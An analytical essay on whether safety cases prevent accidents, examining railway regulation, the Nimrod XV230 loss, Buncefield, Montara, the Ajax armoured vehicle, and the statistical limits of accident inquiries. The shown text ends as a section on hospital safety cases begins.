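The regulator planned to evaluate the new rules. BOMEL's *Monitoring and Evaluation of Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2008) collected baseline data for 2006/07, which was already the first year of the new rules, although some companies would still have been changing over.

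Later reviews relied heavily on surveys. The Office of Rail and Road's *Findings and conclusions from ROGS PIR survey* (2016) reported that the rules had a positive impact on about 70% of respondents. Some respondents thought the rules struck a better balance than the 2000 safety case rules, which they called "more prescriptive". This complaint is surprising because the safety case system was meant to set goals, but it is consistent with Wilkinson's point that a company's own safety case becomes binding once the regulator accepts it.

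The government's second review had even less evidence. RPC's *Railway and Other Guided Transport Systems Safety Regulations*, an opinion from the committee that checks such reviews, notes that only 9% of duty holders responded. The review recommended no changes to the rules and did not try to put a monetary value on their effects. These surveys are reasonable evidence that companies found the new system workable, but they can't show whether it prevented more accidents than the old one.

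### The document or the work behind it?

The 2006 change removed only part of the safety case regime. Companies still had to analyse and manage their risks, and they still could not run trains until the regulator had accepted their arrangements. The regulator also gained the power to revoke a company's certificate. But companies no longer had to produce as full a document, undergo an outside audit or get agreement before making important changes.

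The railway record is therefore weak evidence that these extra requirements were not preventing a large share of fatal accidents by 2006. It provides almost no evidence about what would happen if companies also stopped the underlying safety work, or if a regulator lost the power to refuse permission. Companies may also have kept habits they learned from 12 years of writing safety cases. In that case, introducing the requirement could have been worthwhile even if removing it did little harm.

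Engineers still write safety cases for individual railway signalling projects under a European standard, EN 50126. In *Misuse of safety cases* (Weits and Stanghellini, 2019), two signalling engineers complain that the document can end up determining what safety work gets done and when, although it is supposed to summarise that work. They say teams leave checks until the safety case is due, when fixing a problem may be slow and expensive, and may do only the work that the document needs.

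An approved safety case can discourage improvements, because changing the system means updating the case and having it assessed again. Weits and Stanghellini describe a small error in the calculation of how far away an approaching train might be. The project team decided not to update the safety case, so signallers had to follow a special restriction for a long time. Weits and Stanghellini admit that they simplified and exaggerated their examples, and they say that people closely involved in the projects usually write these safety cases. The incentive they describe is still believable, but the 2006 rules probably weakened it for train companies, which could now notify the regulator of a change without waiting for its agreement.

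## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed the fatal hazard

Accident rates can show whether safety cases helped an industry as a whole, but not how a particular one went wrong. To learn that, we need an accident after which investigators examined the safety case in detail. The best-known example is the loss of XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Work on a safety case for the Nimrod had finished the year before. It listed a fire hazard in the compartment where the fire probably started, and rated the risk as tolerable.

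### How the fire started

XV230 had just taken on fuel in flight. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the crew got two warnings within 90 seconds of finishing, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist near the tail. The pilots headed for Kandahar, but nobody could reach the fire, which was in a part of the lower fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet.

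Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry into the wider causes and published its report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reproduces the executive summary. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the fuel ignited on an exposed hot surface of a duct carrying air from the engines at about 400°C. The duct ran through a "dry bay", a compartment beside a fuel tank that should contain no loose fuel.

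The source of the fuel is less certain. Haddon-Cave thought it had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that the next most likely source was a leak from a coupling between two fuel pipes. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* describes the overflow route. Fuel left one of the tanks through a blow-off valve just ahead of the dry bay, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and got in again through joints and seals. If the fuel took this route, the aircraft was lost without anything breaking first, since the valve and the duct were both working as designed.

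The hazard had built up over 20 years:

- In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted the cross-feed duct. As SPE explains, it let the crew shut engines down in flight and restart them with hot air from another engine.
- In about 1979 British Aerospace, now BAE Systems, added an extra air-conditioning unit that drew on the duct, so hot air ran through it routinely in flight and not just when an engine was starting.
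- In about 1989 British Aerospace permanently fitted equipment for air-to-air refuelling, which could push fuel out of the blow-off valve.

The accident followed years of warnings. Nimrods leaked fuel throughout the 1970s and 1980s, and crews had seen fuel come out of the blow-off valve during refuelling and seep back into the fuselage. In 1998 an RAF review team reported that the fleet was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. According to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

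### How the safety case was made

Ministry of Defence regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft, including old ones. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in 2001. BAE Systems did the first two phases, identifying the hazards and assessing them. The ministry's Nimrod project team managed the contract and did the third phase, dealing with the remaining risks. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

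BAE did not finish its part. It left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning nobody had shown the risk was under control, and 30% "unclassified", with no risk rating. For many of them it recommended only "further work". Hazard H73, a fire involving the cross-feed duct, was both open and unclassified.

At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The ministry's team could have learned this from BAE's reports but did not read them carefully, and it had left a relatively junior person to manage the project without enough supervision. QinetiQ's representative arrived at the critical meeting poorly briefed, and QinetiQ later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017)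 adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The ministry's team then had to rate the hazards that BAE had left open. Engineers usually do this by combining an accident's severity with its likelihood, so a catastrophe can still get an acceptable rating if it is unlikely enough. The team rated H73 "Tolerable". According to a BBC report reposted in *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, an online forum thread, Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, explained at the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". He accepted that they should have graded it higher and taken further action.

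The Military Aviation Authority lists the mistakes behind this judgement. The last column below is my inference about how somebody could have caught each one.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft | How to catch the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A system would detect a fire in the compartment and put it out | The compartment had neither detection nor suppression | Check the drawings or look inside |
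| The duct was in use only when engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight | Ask the aircrew |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others | Inspect a few aircraft |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 | Ask the maintainers for their records |
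| No mention of fuel from the blow-off valve running back into the compartment | Crews had already seen fuel get back into the fuselage this way | Read the incident reports |

The estimated leak rate of one per million flying hours was far too low. At that rate, one leak a fortnight, or 26 a year, would require 26 million flying hours a year, or nearly 3,000 Nimrods in the air day and night. Even if the estimate was meant to apply to each coupling separately, and every aircraft had 500 couplings, six Nimrods would have had to be in the air at all times, which is hard to believe of a fleet short of serviceable aircraft.

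The other mistakes multiply this one, so a few unchecked assumptions can make a serious hazard look negligible. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose starting engines takes five minutes of a ten-hour flight, and ignore the time the duct takes to cool. If the duct is hot only during engine starts, a leak at a random moment has a 1 in 120 chance of happening while it is hot. If the duct is in fact hot for the whole flight, the fire risk is 120 times the estimate. Suppose the analyst also assumes that a suppression system puts out nine fires in ten, but the system does not exist. The estimate is then too low by a factor of 1,200, even before anyone corrects the leak rate.

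### Why nobody checked

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They thought they were writing down something they already knew, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but weaker than it looked. Permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so by 2004 the aircraft had flown with all three design features for about 15 years. If a fire like the one on XV230 happened once every 20 years on average, there would still be a 47% chance of seeing none in 15 years. A safety case is also supposed to cover a specific use in a specific setting, but the RAF had started to fly the Nimrod much more heavily, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the aircraft were getting older.

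Cost cuts and reorganisation also mattered. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years. Haddon-Cave thought this pressure distracted Baber and the team from the safety case. The ministry had also removed a tier of senior officers from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness, which Baber said left him feeling "abandoned". People under this much pressure might have done any safety task poorly, not just a safety case.

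### "Paper safety" and the proposed remedy

Haddon-Cave also criticised military safety cases in general, writing that they had led to a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He listed a dozen common faults. The documents were too long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote them for large fees, sometimes padding them to justify the invoice. Auditors checked that the writers had followed the process, but not whether the argument was any good. The writers also set out to show that the equipment was safe, when they should have looked for reasons it might not be.

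The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod were mostly left out of its safety case. Staff at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's home base, had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. They would also have had trouble reading it, because the only computer with full access to it was at a BAE site in Chadderton.

In his speeches Haddon-Cave doesn't say how many safety cases had these faults, so we can't tell whether the Nimrod's was typical. But witnesses had made much the same complaints to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One senior railway inspector said that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective", and another witness said that auditors chased paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground. The same complaints at two inquiries, eight years apart and in different industries, suggest that the problem was fairly widespread.

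Haddon-Cave did not want to abolish safety cases. In his 2017 speech Haddon-Cave called them "invaluable" if people use them properly. The Review recommended that the ministry:

- rename them "risk cases", because they are about managing risk and not assuming safety
- stop outsourcing them to industry
- give front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing them
- keep one concise risk case for each type of aircraft, owned by the regulator and backed by a single register of risks.

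Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes a modest definition of a risk case: "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP levels".

The advice about operators has the best support, because aircrew or maintainers could have corrected at least three of the five mistakes in the table. The advice against outsourcing has weaker support. In 2017 Haddon-Cave said that the ministry had outsourced the Nimrod safety case entirely, but according to the Review, the ministry's own team did the last phase and rated H73 "Tolerable". Bringing the work in-house would not have helped if the same people had still not read it.

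Renaming the safety case a "risk case" might reduce confirmation bias a little, because its writers would be asked to list risks instead of proving safety. But the Nimrod safety case did list the fatal hazard. Its writers then rated that hazard using false information, which they could also have done in a risk case.

### Did the safety case contribute to the accident?

Critics of safety cases, including Leveson, often cite the Nimrod. It shows that people can complete and sign a worthless safety case, but it is harder to say whether the safety case made the accident more likely.

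The safety case didn't create the hazard. The duct, the air conditioning and the refuelling equipment were all in place more than a decade before anyone started writing it, and XV230 would have been just as dangerous if the ministry had never asked for one.

Some evidence suggests that the safety case delayed a fix by giving false comfort. Haddon-Cave says that BAE's handover lulled the ministry's team and QinetiQ into a false sense of security. The claim that the compartment had fire suppression could also have stopped anyone from worrying about a fire there. Nobody had properly examined the hazard before 2004, but afterwards it was officially rated acceptable, which is arguably worse. Without that rating, an engineer might have taken it more seriously when XV227's duct burst three months after the August 2004 meeting.

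On the other hand, nobody seems to have been planning to fix the problem. People had ignored the leaks for decades and dismissed the 1998 warning before the safety case existed. Most of the staff at Kinloss had never heard of the safety case, so it can't have given them much comfort. It took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, which could have paid for a lot of inspections, but there is no sign that anyone would have spent the money that way. I suspect the false comfort did some harm, but that the accident would probably have happened without it.

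The safety case's clearest failure was that it did not prevent an accident it had a good chance of preventing. Haddon-Cave concluded that if it had been prepared with "proper skill, care and attention", the fire risks would have been found and dealt with, and XV230 would not have been lost.

The first part of this seems right. Haddon-Cave knew where the fire had been, so hindsight made the hazard look more obvious than it was in 2004. The route from the blow-off valve would have been easy to miss. But nobody needed to find it. The safety case had already identified a duct fire as a hazard, and leaking couplings were reason enough to act once somebody had noticed that the duct was hot in flight and that nothing would put out a fire.

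The second part, that somebody would have dealt with the risk, is likely but less certain. AIN (2008) reports that after the crash the RAF suspended air-to-air refuelling of its Nimrods and stopped using some of the hot-air systems. It could have given the same orders in 2004, two years before XV230 was lost, without waiting for a new design. Baber told the inquest that the team would not have passed the aircraft as safe to fly had it known then what it knew later. But commanders wanted long flights over Afghanistan and Iraq, and giving up refuelling would have been much harder before the crash, which killed 14 people.

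Even then, a safety case may not have been the only way to find the hazard. In a zonal hazard assessment, engineers go through an aircraft compartment by compartment and ask how neighbouring systems could affect each other. AAPWG, a working group on ageing military aircraft, advises that an aircraft in service for some time will probably need one for the whole airframe. Such an assessment could support a safety case, but engineers can do it without writing one.

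Unlike offshore and railway safety cases at the time, the Nimrod safety case also had no separate regulator that could refuse it. The ministry operated the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and approved it, and the ministry's independent adviser signed it without reading it. The accident is therefore strong evidence against relying on a safety case that an organisation approves for itself, but much weaker evidence about a full safety case regime with a separate regulator.

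### Objections to the Review

*BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quotes BAE's response that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined". This is reasonable as a point about the source of the fuel. Enemy forces cut short the investigation at the crash site, most of the wreckage later disappeared, and investigators had to rely on photographs and recovered recorders. The coroner also disagreed with Haddon-Cave about the fuel source, and Haddon-Cave thought the coroner's finding went against the evidence. But BAE's point does little to excuse the safety case, because the duct was hot in flight and the compartment had no fire suppression, whichever way the fuel got in.

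A more serious objection is that Haddon-Cave blamed the wrong people. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a web page, argues that the decline in airworthiness began with a 1987 RAF supply policy, and that auditors had warned about its effects throughout the 1990s. According to the page, Haddon-Cave had this evidence but dated the failures to 1998 without explaining why. The page also defends Baber on the grounds that the Nimrod should already have had a continuously maintained safety case when he took over, and that he did more than his predecessors by commissioning one.

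The page is openly partisan, but an earlier date would fit what we know about the leaks. The defence of Baber is also partly fair, because it is easier to blame someone who commissioned a safety case and supervised it badly than people who never commissioned one. If the critic is right, senior officers of the 1980s and 1990s bear more of the responsibility. The safety case's mistakes would be the same, but the ministry's failure to catch them would look less like a result of the cuts after 1998.

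The coroner wanted the fleet grounded until the RAF had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave rejected this as a misunderstanding of ALARP, and also rejected the coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety". He thought the problem lay in structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference. Some families were not satisfied with the official answers. Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures* describes how Graham Knight, whose son died on XV230, spent more than a year investigating and filing freedom of information requests.

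### What changed in military aviation

The government accepted almost all of the Review's recommendations. Haddon-Cave counts 84 of them, while Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* counts 90. The biggest change was a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which is part of the ministry but separate from the people who operate the aircraft.

The ministry did not follow Haddon-Cave's advice on risk cases exactly. It still calls them safety cases, and once an aircraft is in service, the safety case belongs to a named senior officer responsible for operating the aircraft, not to the regulator. Giving it to the officer is probably better than what Haddon-Cave proposed, because a regulator that owned a safety case would have to judge its own work. The officer must now produce a report on the safety case before flying begins and every year afterwards,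 and the regulator reviews it. Projects to buy new aircraft must also submit earlier versions, while the design can still change.

The old problems did not go away quickly. The Military Aviation Authority admits that safety cases were "all too often" just a store of evidence with no argument connecting it. Its audits also found that people had a poor understanding of how to develop and use safety cases, especially when buying new aircraft. The regulator commissioned research into these problems, which reported in October 2016, seven years after the Review, and rewrote its rules as a result. It's a good sign that the regulator looked for these faults and published them, but they suggest that paper safety is hard to get rid of even after it has been criticised.

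No study appears to compare British military accident rates before and after these reforms, and there were too few Nimrod losses to show whether the reforms worked. The regulator's manual lists three losses before XV230, caused by bird strikes, electrical and mechanical failures, and a stall. Together with XV230, that is about one loss every nine years. The RAF lost no more Nimrods of this version between XV230 and the version's retirement in March 2010, but there was about a two in three chance of that even if nothing had improved. Military aviation as a whole would give researchers more accidents to count, but Britain also retired other old aircraft and wound down operations in Iraq and Afghanistan while the new regulator was getting started, and those changes could explain any fall in the accident rate.

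## Other accidents where a safety case was in place

The Nimrod's safety case listed the fatal hazard but rated it too low. Safety cases failed in other ways at an English fuel depot in 2005, at an Australian oil well in 2009, and for a British armoured vehicle that may have damaged soldiers' hearing in 2020 and made more soldiers ill in 2025.

### Buncefield: an explosion nobody had planned for

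Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire. The tank's level gauge stuck at about 3 a.m., so the control room screen showed a steady level while the petrol kept rising. A separate switch meant to stop the flow when the tank was full also failed. Petrol poured over the top from about 5:37 and formed a low cloud of vapour, which exploded at 6:01. The explosion injured more than 40 people. Nobody died, largely because the business park next door was almost empty.

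British law required the depot's operator to write a safety report, the onshore equivalent of a safety case, and HSE and the Environment Agency to assess it. The official investigation board, whose final report came out in 2008, found that people in the industry had assumed the worst realistic accident at such a depot was a large pool of burning fuel. HSE's advice on building near the depot rested on the same assumption, so its assessors were unlikely to challenge it.

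The assumption was wrong, and earlier explosions were evidence against it. Vapour clouds from overfilled petrol tanks had exploded at Newark, New Jersey, in 1983 and at Naples in 1985. The violence of the Buncefield blast was harder to foresee. Investigators eventually concluded that trees and undergrowth around the site had probably sped up the flame.

But the operator did not need to foresee the explosion to prevent it, because the risk of a pool fire was already a good reason not to overfill a tank. The regulators' 2011 report, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?*, describes how both protections failed. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and nobody had found out why. Like the isolation valve above the ammonia vessel, the backup switch's test lever could disable a working device. The lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the manufacturer had not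 made this clear. The installer thought the padlock was only there to stop tampering, and nobody fitted one.

The regulators mainly blamed management. Staff had little control over when fuel arrived, the depot was handling far more of it than in earlier decades, and keeping fuel moving came before safety.

### Montara: the well was in a different document

On 21 August 2009, oil and gas burst out of a well at the Montara field in the Timor Sea. All 69 people on the *West Atlas* drilling rig got off safely, but the well leaked for more than ten weeks and later caught fire.

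Australia's offshore safety regulator had accepted the rig's safety case, but the regulator was not responsible for the integrity of the well. The operator, PTTEP Australasia, described the well's design in separate plans, which the Northern Territory's Department of Resources approved. So the argument for the well's integrity, which mattered most in the accident, was largely outside the safety case.

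Under the plans, cement at the bottom of the well and two pressure-tight caps higher up would hold back the oil. The commission of inquiry under David Borthwick, a former senior civil servant, reported in 2010 that none of the three was working. The cement was defective, and the company had not tested it properly. The crew had never fitted one of the caps. They removed the other the day before the blowout to clean threads that had rusted because the first cap was missing, and did not put it back. Borthwick also doubted that caps of this kind should count as protection against a blowout.

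Borthwick mainly blamed the company for poor practices that extended far beyond this well, and called the blowout an accident waiting to happen. He also heavily criticized the Department of Resources for a "minimalist" approach to regulation. In 2011 Australia gave responsibility for wells to the offshore safety regulator.

Montara is a debatable example of a failed safety case. Supporters of safety cases can fairly say that nobody had made one for the well. Critics can reply that a regime has a serious flaw if it lets an operator drill with an accepted safety case while the main hazard is covered in someone else's documents. Both points seem right, and the accident is a good argument for checking what a safety case leaves out.

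### Ajax in 2020: a calculation instead of a measurement

Ajax is a family of six tracked armoured vehicles that General Dynamics builds for the British Army. The Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021) describes in unusual detail how people used the vehicles' safety case.

The case had three parts. The first set out what the vehicle had to achieve. General Dynamics and the ministry's procurement arm signed the second, which argued that the design was safe. The procurement arm and the Army signed the third, which argued that soldiers could operate it safely.

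In December 2018 the ministry's procurement arm issued a safety notice about high vibration on early Ajax vehicles. It told crews to use a noise and vibration calculator from General Dynamics, which used conditions such as speed and terrain to work out how long they could safely spend in the vehicle. The calculator drew on a small dataset, mostly from the manufacturer, and left out some sources of noise and vibration. The safety case therefore relied on figures that were too low.

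The calculation also depended on how much noise the headset blocked. British law limits the noise reaching a worker's ear to a daily average of 87 decibels over eight hours. Maximum levels in Ajax were around 117. Ten decibels more means ten times the sound energy, so 30 decibels more means 1,000 times. At a constant 117 decibels, an unprotected ear would get a full day's allowance in about 29 seconds:

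8 hours ÷ 1,000 = 28.8 seconds

A headset that blocked 30 decibels would bring the limit back up to eight hours, but one that blocked 20 would allow only 48 minutes. The vehicle was not always at its noisiest, so real limits would be longer. In 2019 crews switched from the manufacturer's headsets to the Army's standard ones, which the ministry did not class as protective equipment. The calculator did not properly allow for how the Army headsets worked with the vehicle's communications system.

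Several people said that something was wrong before the first soldier reported symptoms:

- In late 2019 the Army's trials unit exceeded the vibration limit on the first three days of a trial. It asked for measuring equipment on every vehicle and a rapid engineering fix.
- In January 2020 the ministry's own scientists at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) warned that the calculator might be giving figures that were too low.
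- In February the trials unit's commanding officer advised against going ahead, and called relying on the manufacturer's unverified data "unethical".
- In May the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's internal safety watchdog, circulated a report headed "Serious Safety Concerns with AJAX". It withdrew the report three days later, over the quality of the evidence and a lack of consultation.

The trials went ahead in March 2020, after the trials unit said it was content with extra precautions. Five soldiers reported possible vibration symptoms in July, and three reported possible hearing loss in August. Officials signed the third part of the safety case that month, and a second regiment began training in September. The ministry banned driving the vehicles in November, allowed limited use from February 2021, and stopped all use that June.

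By December 2021 the ministry had identified 310 people exposed to the noise and vibration. Of these, 238 were back on duty with no effect on their health, 17 were still seeing specialists, 11 had been advised to limit their exposure to noise for the long term, and four had left the forces, some for reasons related to hearing loss. The other 40 had not been assessed. Seven of the 11 had hearing problems before they worked on Ajax, and the ministry had not established that the vehicle caused anyone's hearing loss.

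The officials did have conflicting evidence. General Dynamics' own crews said they had no such problems. The Army's reporting system was also poor. By November 2020 its central incident office had received only 12 reports of noise or vibration, while a spreadsheet at the trials unit listed 75 cases with symptoms or possible injury between June 2020 and June 2021. But the review concluded that the combined evidence was enough to stop the trials, and that officials kept asking for more data when they should have trusted the experts and crews.

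The ministry's land safety regulator required a safety case and specified its structure, but had no part in approving it, and no other regulator could have refused it. The review recommended giving the land regulator a role modelled on that of the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator created after the Nimrod inquiry.

### Ajax in 2025: safe if maintained correctly

On 23 July 2025, Ajax met its criteria for initial operating capability, the point at which the Army can first use a vehicle on operations, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *General Dynamics* page. Before announcing this in November, the minister, Luke Pollard, asked for assurances that the vehicle was safe. UK Defence Journal's *Defence minister received assurances from chiefs Ajax was safe* reports that the head of the Army and the acting head of procurement gave them in writing.

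Just over two weeks after the announcement, the Army halted an exercise called Titan Storm because soldiers were falling ill. UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures* reports that 35 soldiers had symptoms, which turned out to be unrelated to Ajax in two cases. The Army paused training with the vehicle, and the ministry halted trials soon afterwards. A ministerial review in January 2026 found that officials' advice had technically described Ajax as safe to operate but had left out the "full breadth of known aggregated safety risk". The ministry removed the official in charge of the programme.

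The Army's investigators found no single cause. In an April statement to Parliament, Pollard (2026) reported that noise and vibration had been below the legal limits. The likely causes were a combination of wrongly tensioned tracks, loose or missing bolts, cold, poor air inside the vehicle, and differences in training and experience. So this may not have been a repeat of the 2020 problem. Soldiers could have fallen ill even if a safety case had correctly argued that Ajax met the noise and vibration limits.

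A panel of 51 outside experts reached a similar verdict in July. According to the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026), they agreed that the vehicle was safe "when operated and maintained within the correct parameters", and made 41 recommendations. LBC reported that Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly, a senior procurement officer, had already told MPs that the vehicles on the exercise were not operated and maintained within those parameters.

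This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a safety case applies only if people can keep to the conditions it assumes, and soldiers using Ajax in war may be unable to. UK Defence Journal's *Unrealistic expectations placed on Ajax crews says PAC* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee objected to expecting soldiers to do maintenance checks every time they stop, since they may need to use the vehicle for long periods in combat. The committee also complained that the ministry had never clearly explained how the exercise exceeded the vehicle's limits.

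The latest inquiry, by Jonathan Simcock, a specialist in large government projects, supports the committee. *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the finding in his report of 30 November 2026 that the vehicle's quality in November 2025 was "well short" of what real operations would need. Simcock found many faults in design and manufacture that made Ajax unreliable and difficult to maintain. This is compatible with the experts' verdict, because a vehicle that is safe when perfectly maintained can be so hard to maintain that it rarely gets the maintenance it needs.

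Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reports that Simcock's review found no evidence that leaders knowingly concealed safety concerns. The review blamed excessive optimism, poor communication, and failures to listen and to check. If trials succeed, the new money will help pay for a device that tensions the tracks automatically, which is a better control than telling tired soldiers to check the tracks.

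### Which failures a better argument could have caught

Most of these accidents involved more than one kind of failure:

| Failure | Examples | Could a better argument have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard not imagined | Buncefield's vapour cloud; perhaps the mix of causes in Ajax in 2025 | Only with a better search for hazards |
| Hazard known but underrated | Noise and vibration in Ajax in 2020; the duct fire on the Nimrod | Yes |
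| Controls described but not maintained | Buncefield's gauge and switch; Montara's caps; Ajax's tracks and bolts in 2025 | Partly |
| Review late or weak | Montara's well plans; Ajax's safety case in 2020 | No |
| Warnings overridden | Ajax in 2019 and 2020 | No |

A written argument is most useful when people underrate a hazard. Someone who has to give written evidence that crews will stay below the noise limit is likely to notice that the evidence is a calculation based on the manufacturer's data. The obvious next step is to put a meter in the vehicle. In December 2019 General Dynamics acknowledged that the vehicles needed measuring equipment, but the 2021 review found no evidence that it had installed any. The Navy's medical institute took measurements in August 2020, after soldiers had reported symptoms.

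Controls that exist only on paper are harder to catch with a safety case. The case can require a test of the whole system, not just its parts, which might have revealed the need for Buncefield's padlock. It can also require a photograph or pressure chart as proof that a cap is in place. But that proof goes out of date, as it did at Montara when the crew removed the remaining cap, and after that only someone at the well could have noticed.

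Whether a safety case covers an unexpected hazard depends much less on the structure of its argument than on the list of hazards its writers start with. Even a logically perfect argument that Buncefield could survive a pool fire would not have addressed a vapour cloud explosion. Engineers would have found that hazard by searching past accidents, which they can do without writing a safety case.

Better arguments would have helped least with the warnings on Ajax, because the trials unit and the scientists who gave them had already made a good argument and identified the exact piece of evidence that was unreliable. They needed the power to stop the trials, or a regulator who had it. Civil Service World's *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review* reports that an earlier inquiry by Clive Sheldon found Dstl's concerns were often not resolved to its satisfaction.

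The ministry had made this worse in 2014 by agreeing to start manufacturing Ajax before it had finished testing the design. When bad results came in, it had already paid for vehicles that would need rebuilding, and each delay to the trials further delayed a programme that was already late.

### Why a list of accidents cannot show that safety cases fail

A list of accidents such as Nimrod, Buncefield, Montara and Ajax would not show that safety cases do not work, even if it were ten times as long.

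Suppose an industry has 1,000 sites and 950 of them, or 95%, have an accepted safety case. Suppose also that safety cases halve the risk of a major accident, from 2% to 1% over some period. We would then expect:

- 950 × 1% = 9.5 accidents at sites with a safety case
- 50 × 2% = 1 accident at sites without one.

So about 90% of accidents (9.5 out of 10.5) would happen at sites where a regulator had accepted the safety case, even though safety cases were preventing half the accidents there.

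The useful comparison is between that 90% and the share of sites with safety cases. If safety cases made no difference, 95% of accidents would happen at those sites, and if they doubled the risk, about 97% would. These figures are so close that it would take roughly 200 major accidents to tell a halved risk from an unchanged one with reasonable confidence. Where the law requires every site to have a safety case, 100% of accidents happen at sites with one, whether safety cases help, harm or do nothing.

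The list is also selective, because inquiries almost exclusively study failures. If a safety case leads someone to fit a lock to a valve and that prevents an explosion, no inquiry follows. Inquiry reports would therefore look much the same even if safety cases prevented nine accidents in ten.

An inquiry can establish how a particular safety case failed. Investigators can find out that a padlock was missing, or that an official received a warning in January and approved a trial in March. Accident statistics don't contain such details, and other sites can act on these details straight away. In 2006, for example, HSE warned others who used the type of switch that had failed at Buncefield. Inquiries can also refute very strong claims, such as that an accepted safety case proves safety.

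Accident inquiries are less reliable on how much each flaw mattered. Suppose investigators find that the safety case behind an accident was too long and badly reviewed. If they examine only that accident, they cannot tell how much these flaws contributed, because perhaps half the safety cases in the industry are just as bad, and the other sites had no accident. To find out, someone would also have to examine a sample of safety cases from sites without accidents, ideally without telling the reviewers which were which.

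### Inquiries that recommend safety cases

The same problem undermines some of the best-known support for safety cases. Lord Cullen recommended them after Piper Alpha, as did the National Commission after Deepwater Horizon and the Chemical Safety Board after the Chevron refinery fire. All three accidents happened where the law did not require a safety case, and investigators found hazards that a good analysis would probably have revealed.

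If no site has a safety case, 100% of accidents happen at sites without one, which is no more informative than the earlier 100% figure. The investigators also had to imagine what the missing safety case would have been like, and it is natural to imagine a good one. Cullen could picture a safety case that identified the danger from the gas pipelines feeding the fire on Piper Alpha, but the one the platform's operator would actually have written in 1987 might have been as poor as the Nimrod's.

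The recommendations may still be right, since Cullen and the others also had expert testimony and, in the later inquiries, experience from other countries. But inquiries tend to recommend a safety case when there was none and a better one when the existing one was bad. If they always do this, no accident can count as evidence against safety cases.

We also can't assume that an inquiry's recommendations work. The 2021 review of Ajax made more than 20 recommendations, and Sheldon's review followed in 2023. In 2026, Simcock found many of the same shortcomings, even though the leaders were all new.

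## Hospitals and medical devices

Hospitals harm patients far more often than oil platforms explode, so medicine should be one of the easiest fields in which to test whether safety cases work. The evidence comes from three attempts: a programme in which nine British hospitals wrote safety cases, a legal requirement for health software in England, and an American request to the makers of drug pumps. None has produced a good measurement of harm to patients, but all three show something about how people write and use safety cases.

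### What the nine hospitals did

Safer Clinical Systems ran from 2011 to 2016. A team at Warwick University designed it, and the Health Foundation, a charity, paid for it. At each hospital, a group of clinicians and managers chose a clinical pathway, the series of steps by which patients get a particular kind of care. The pathways included prescribing on an emergency ward, the handover between day and night staff, and the treatment of suspected sepsis.

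According to *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the teams had to map the pathway, use structured tools to look for ways it could fail, and choose controls. Then they wrote a safety case, which had to include a claim about how safe the pathway now was and an argument that they had reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The safety case was intended for the hospital's own executives and board, and no regulator would read it.

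The researchers carried out 143 interviews, 15 of them with senior leaders, and analysed 13 safety cases. A fourteenth was due, but the hospital responsible struggled with the programme and never produced it.

| | Median | Range | Safety cases that gave a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages, without summary and appendices | 20 | 14–40 | 13 |
| Hazards or ways the pathway could fail | 22 | 5–99 | 11 |
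| High-risk hazards | 7.5 | 4–36 | 8 |
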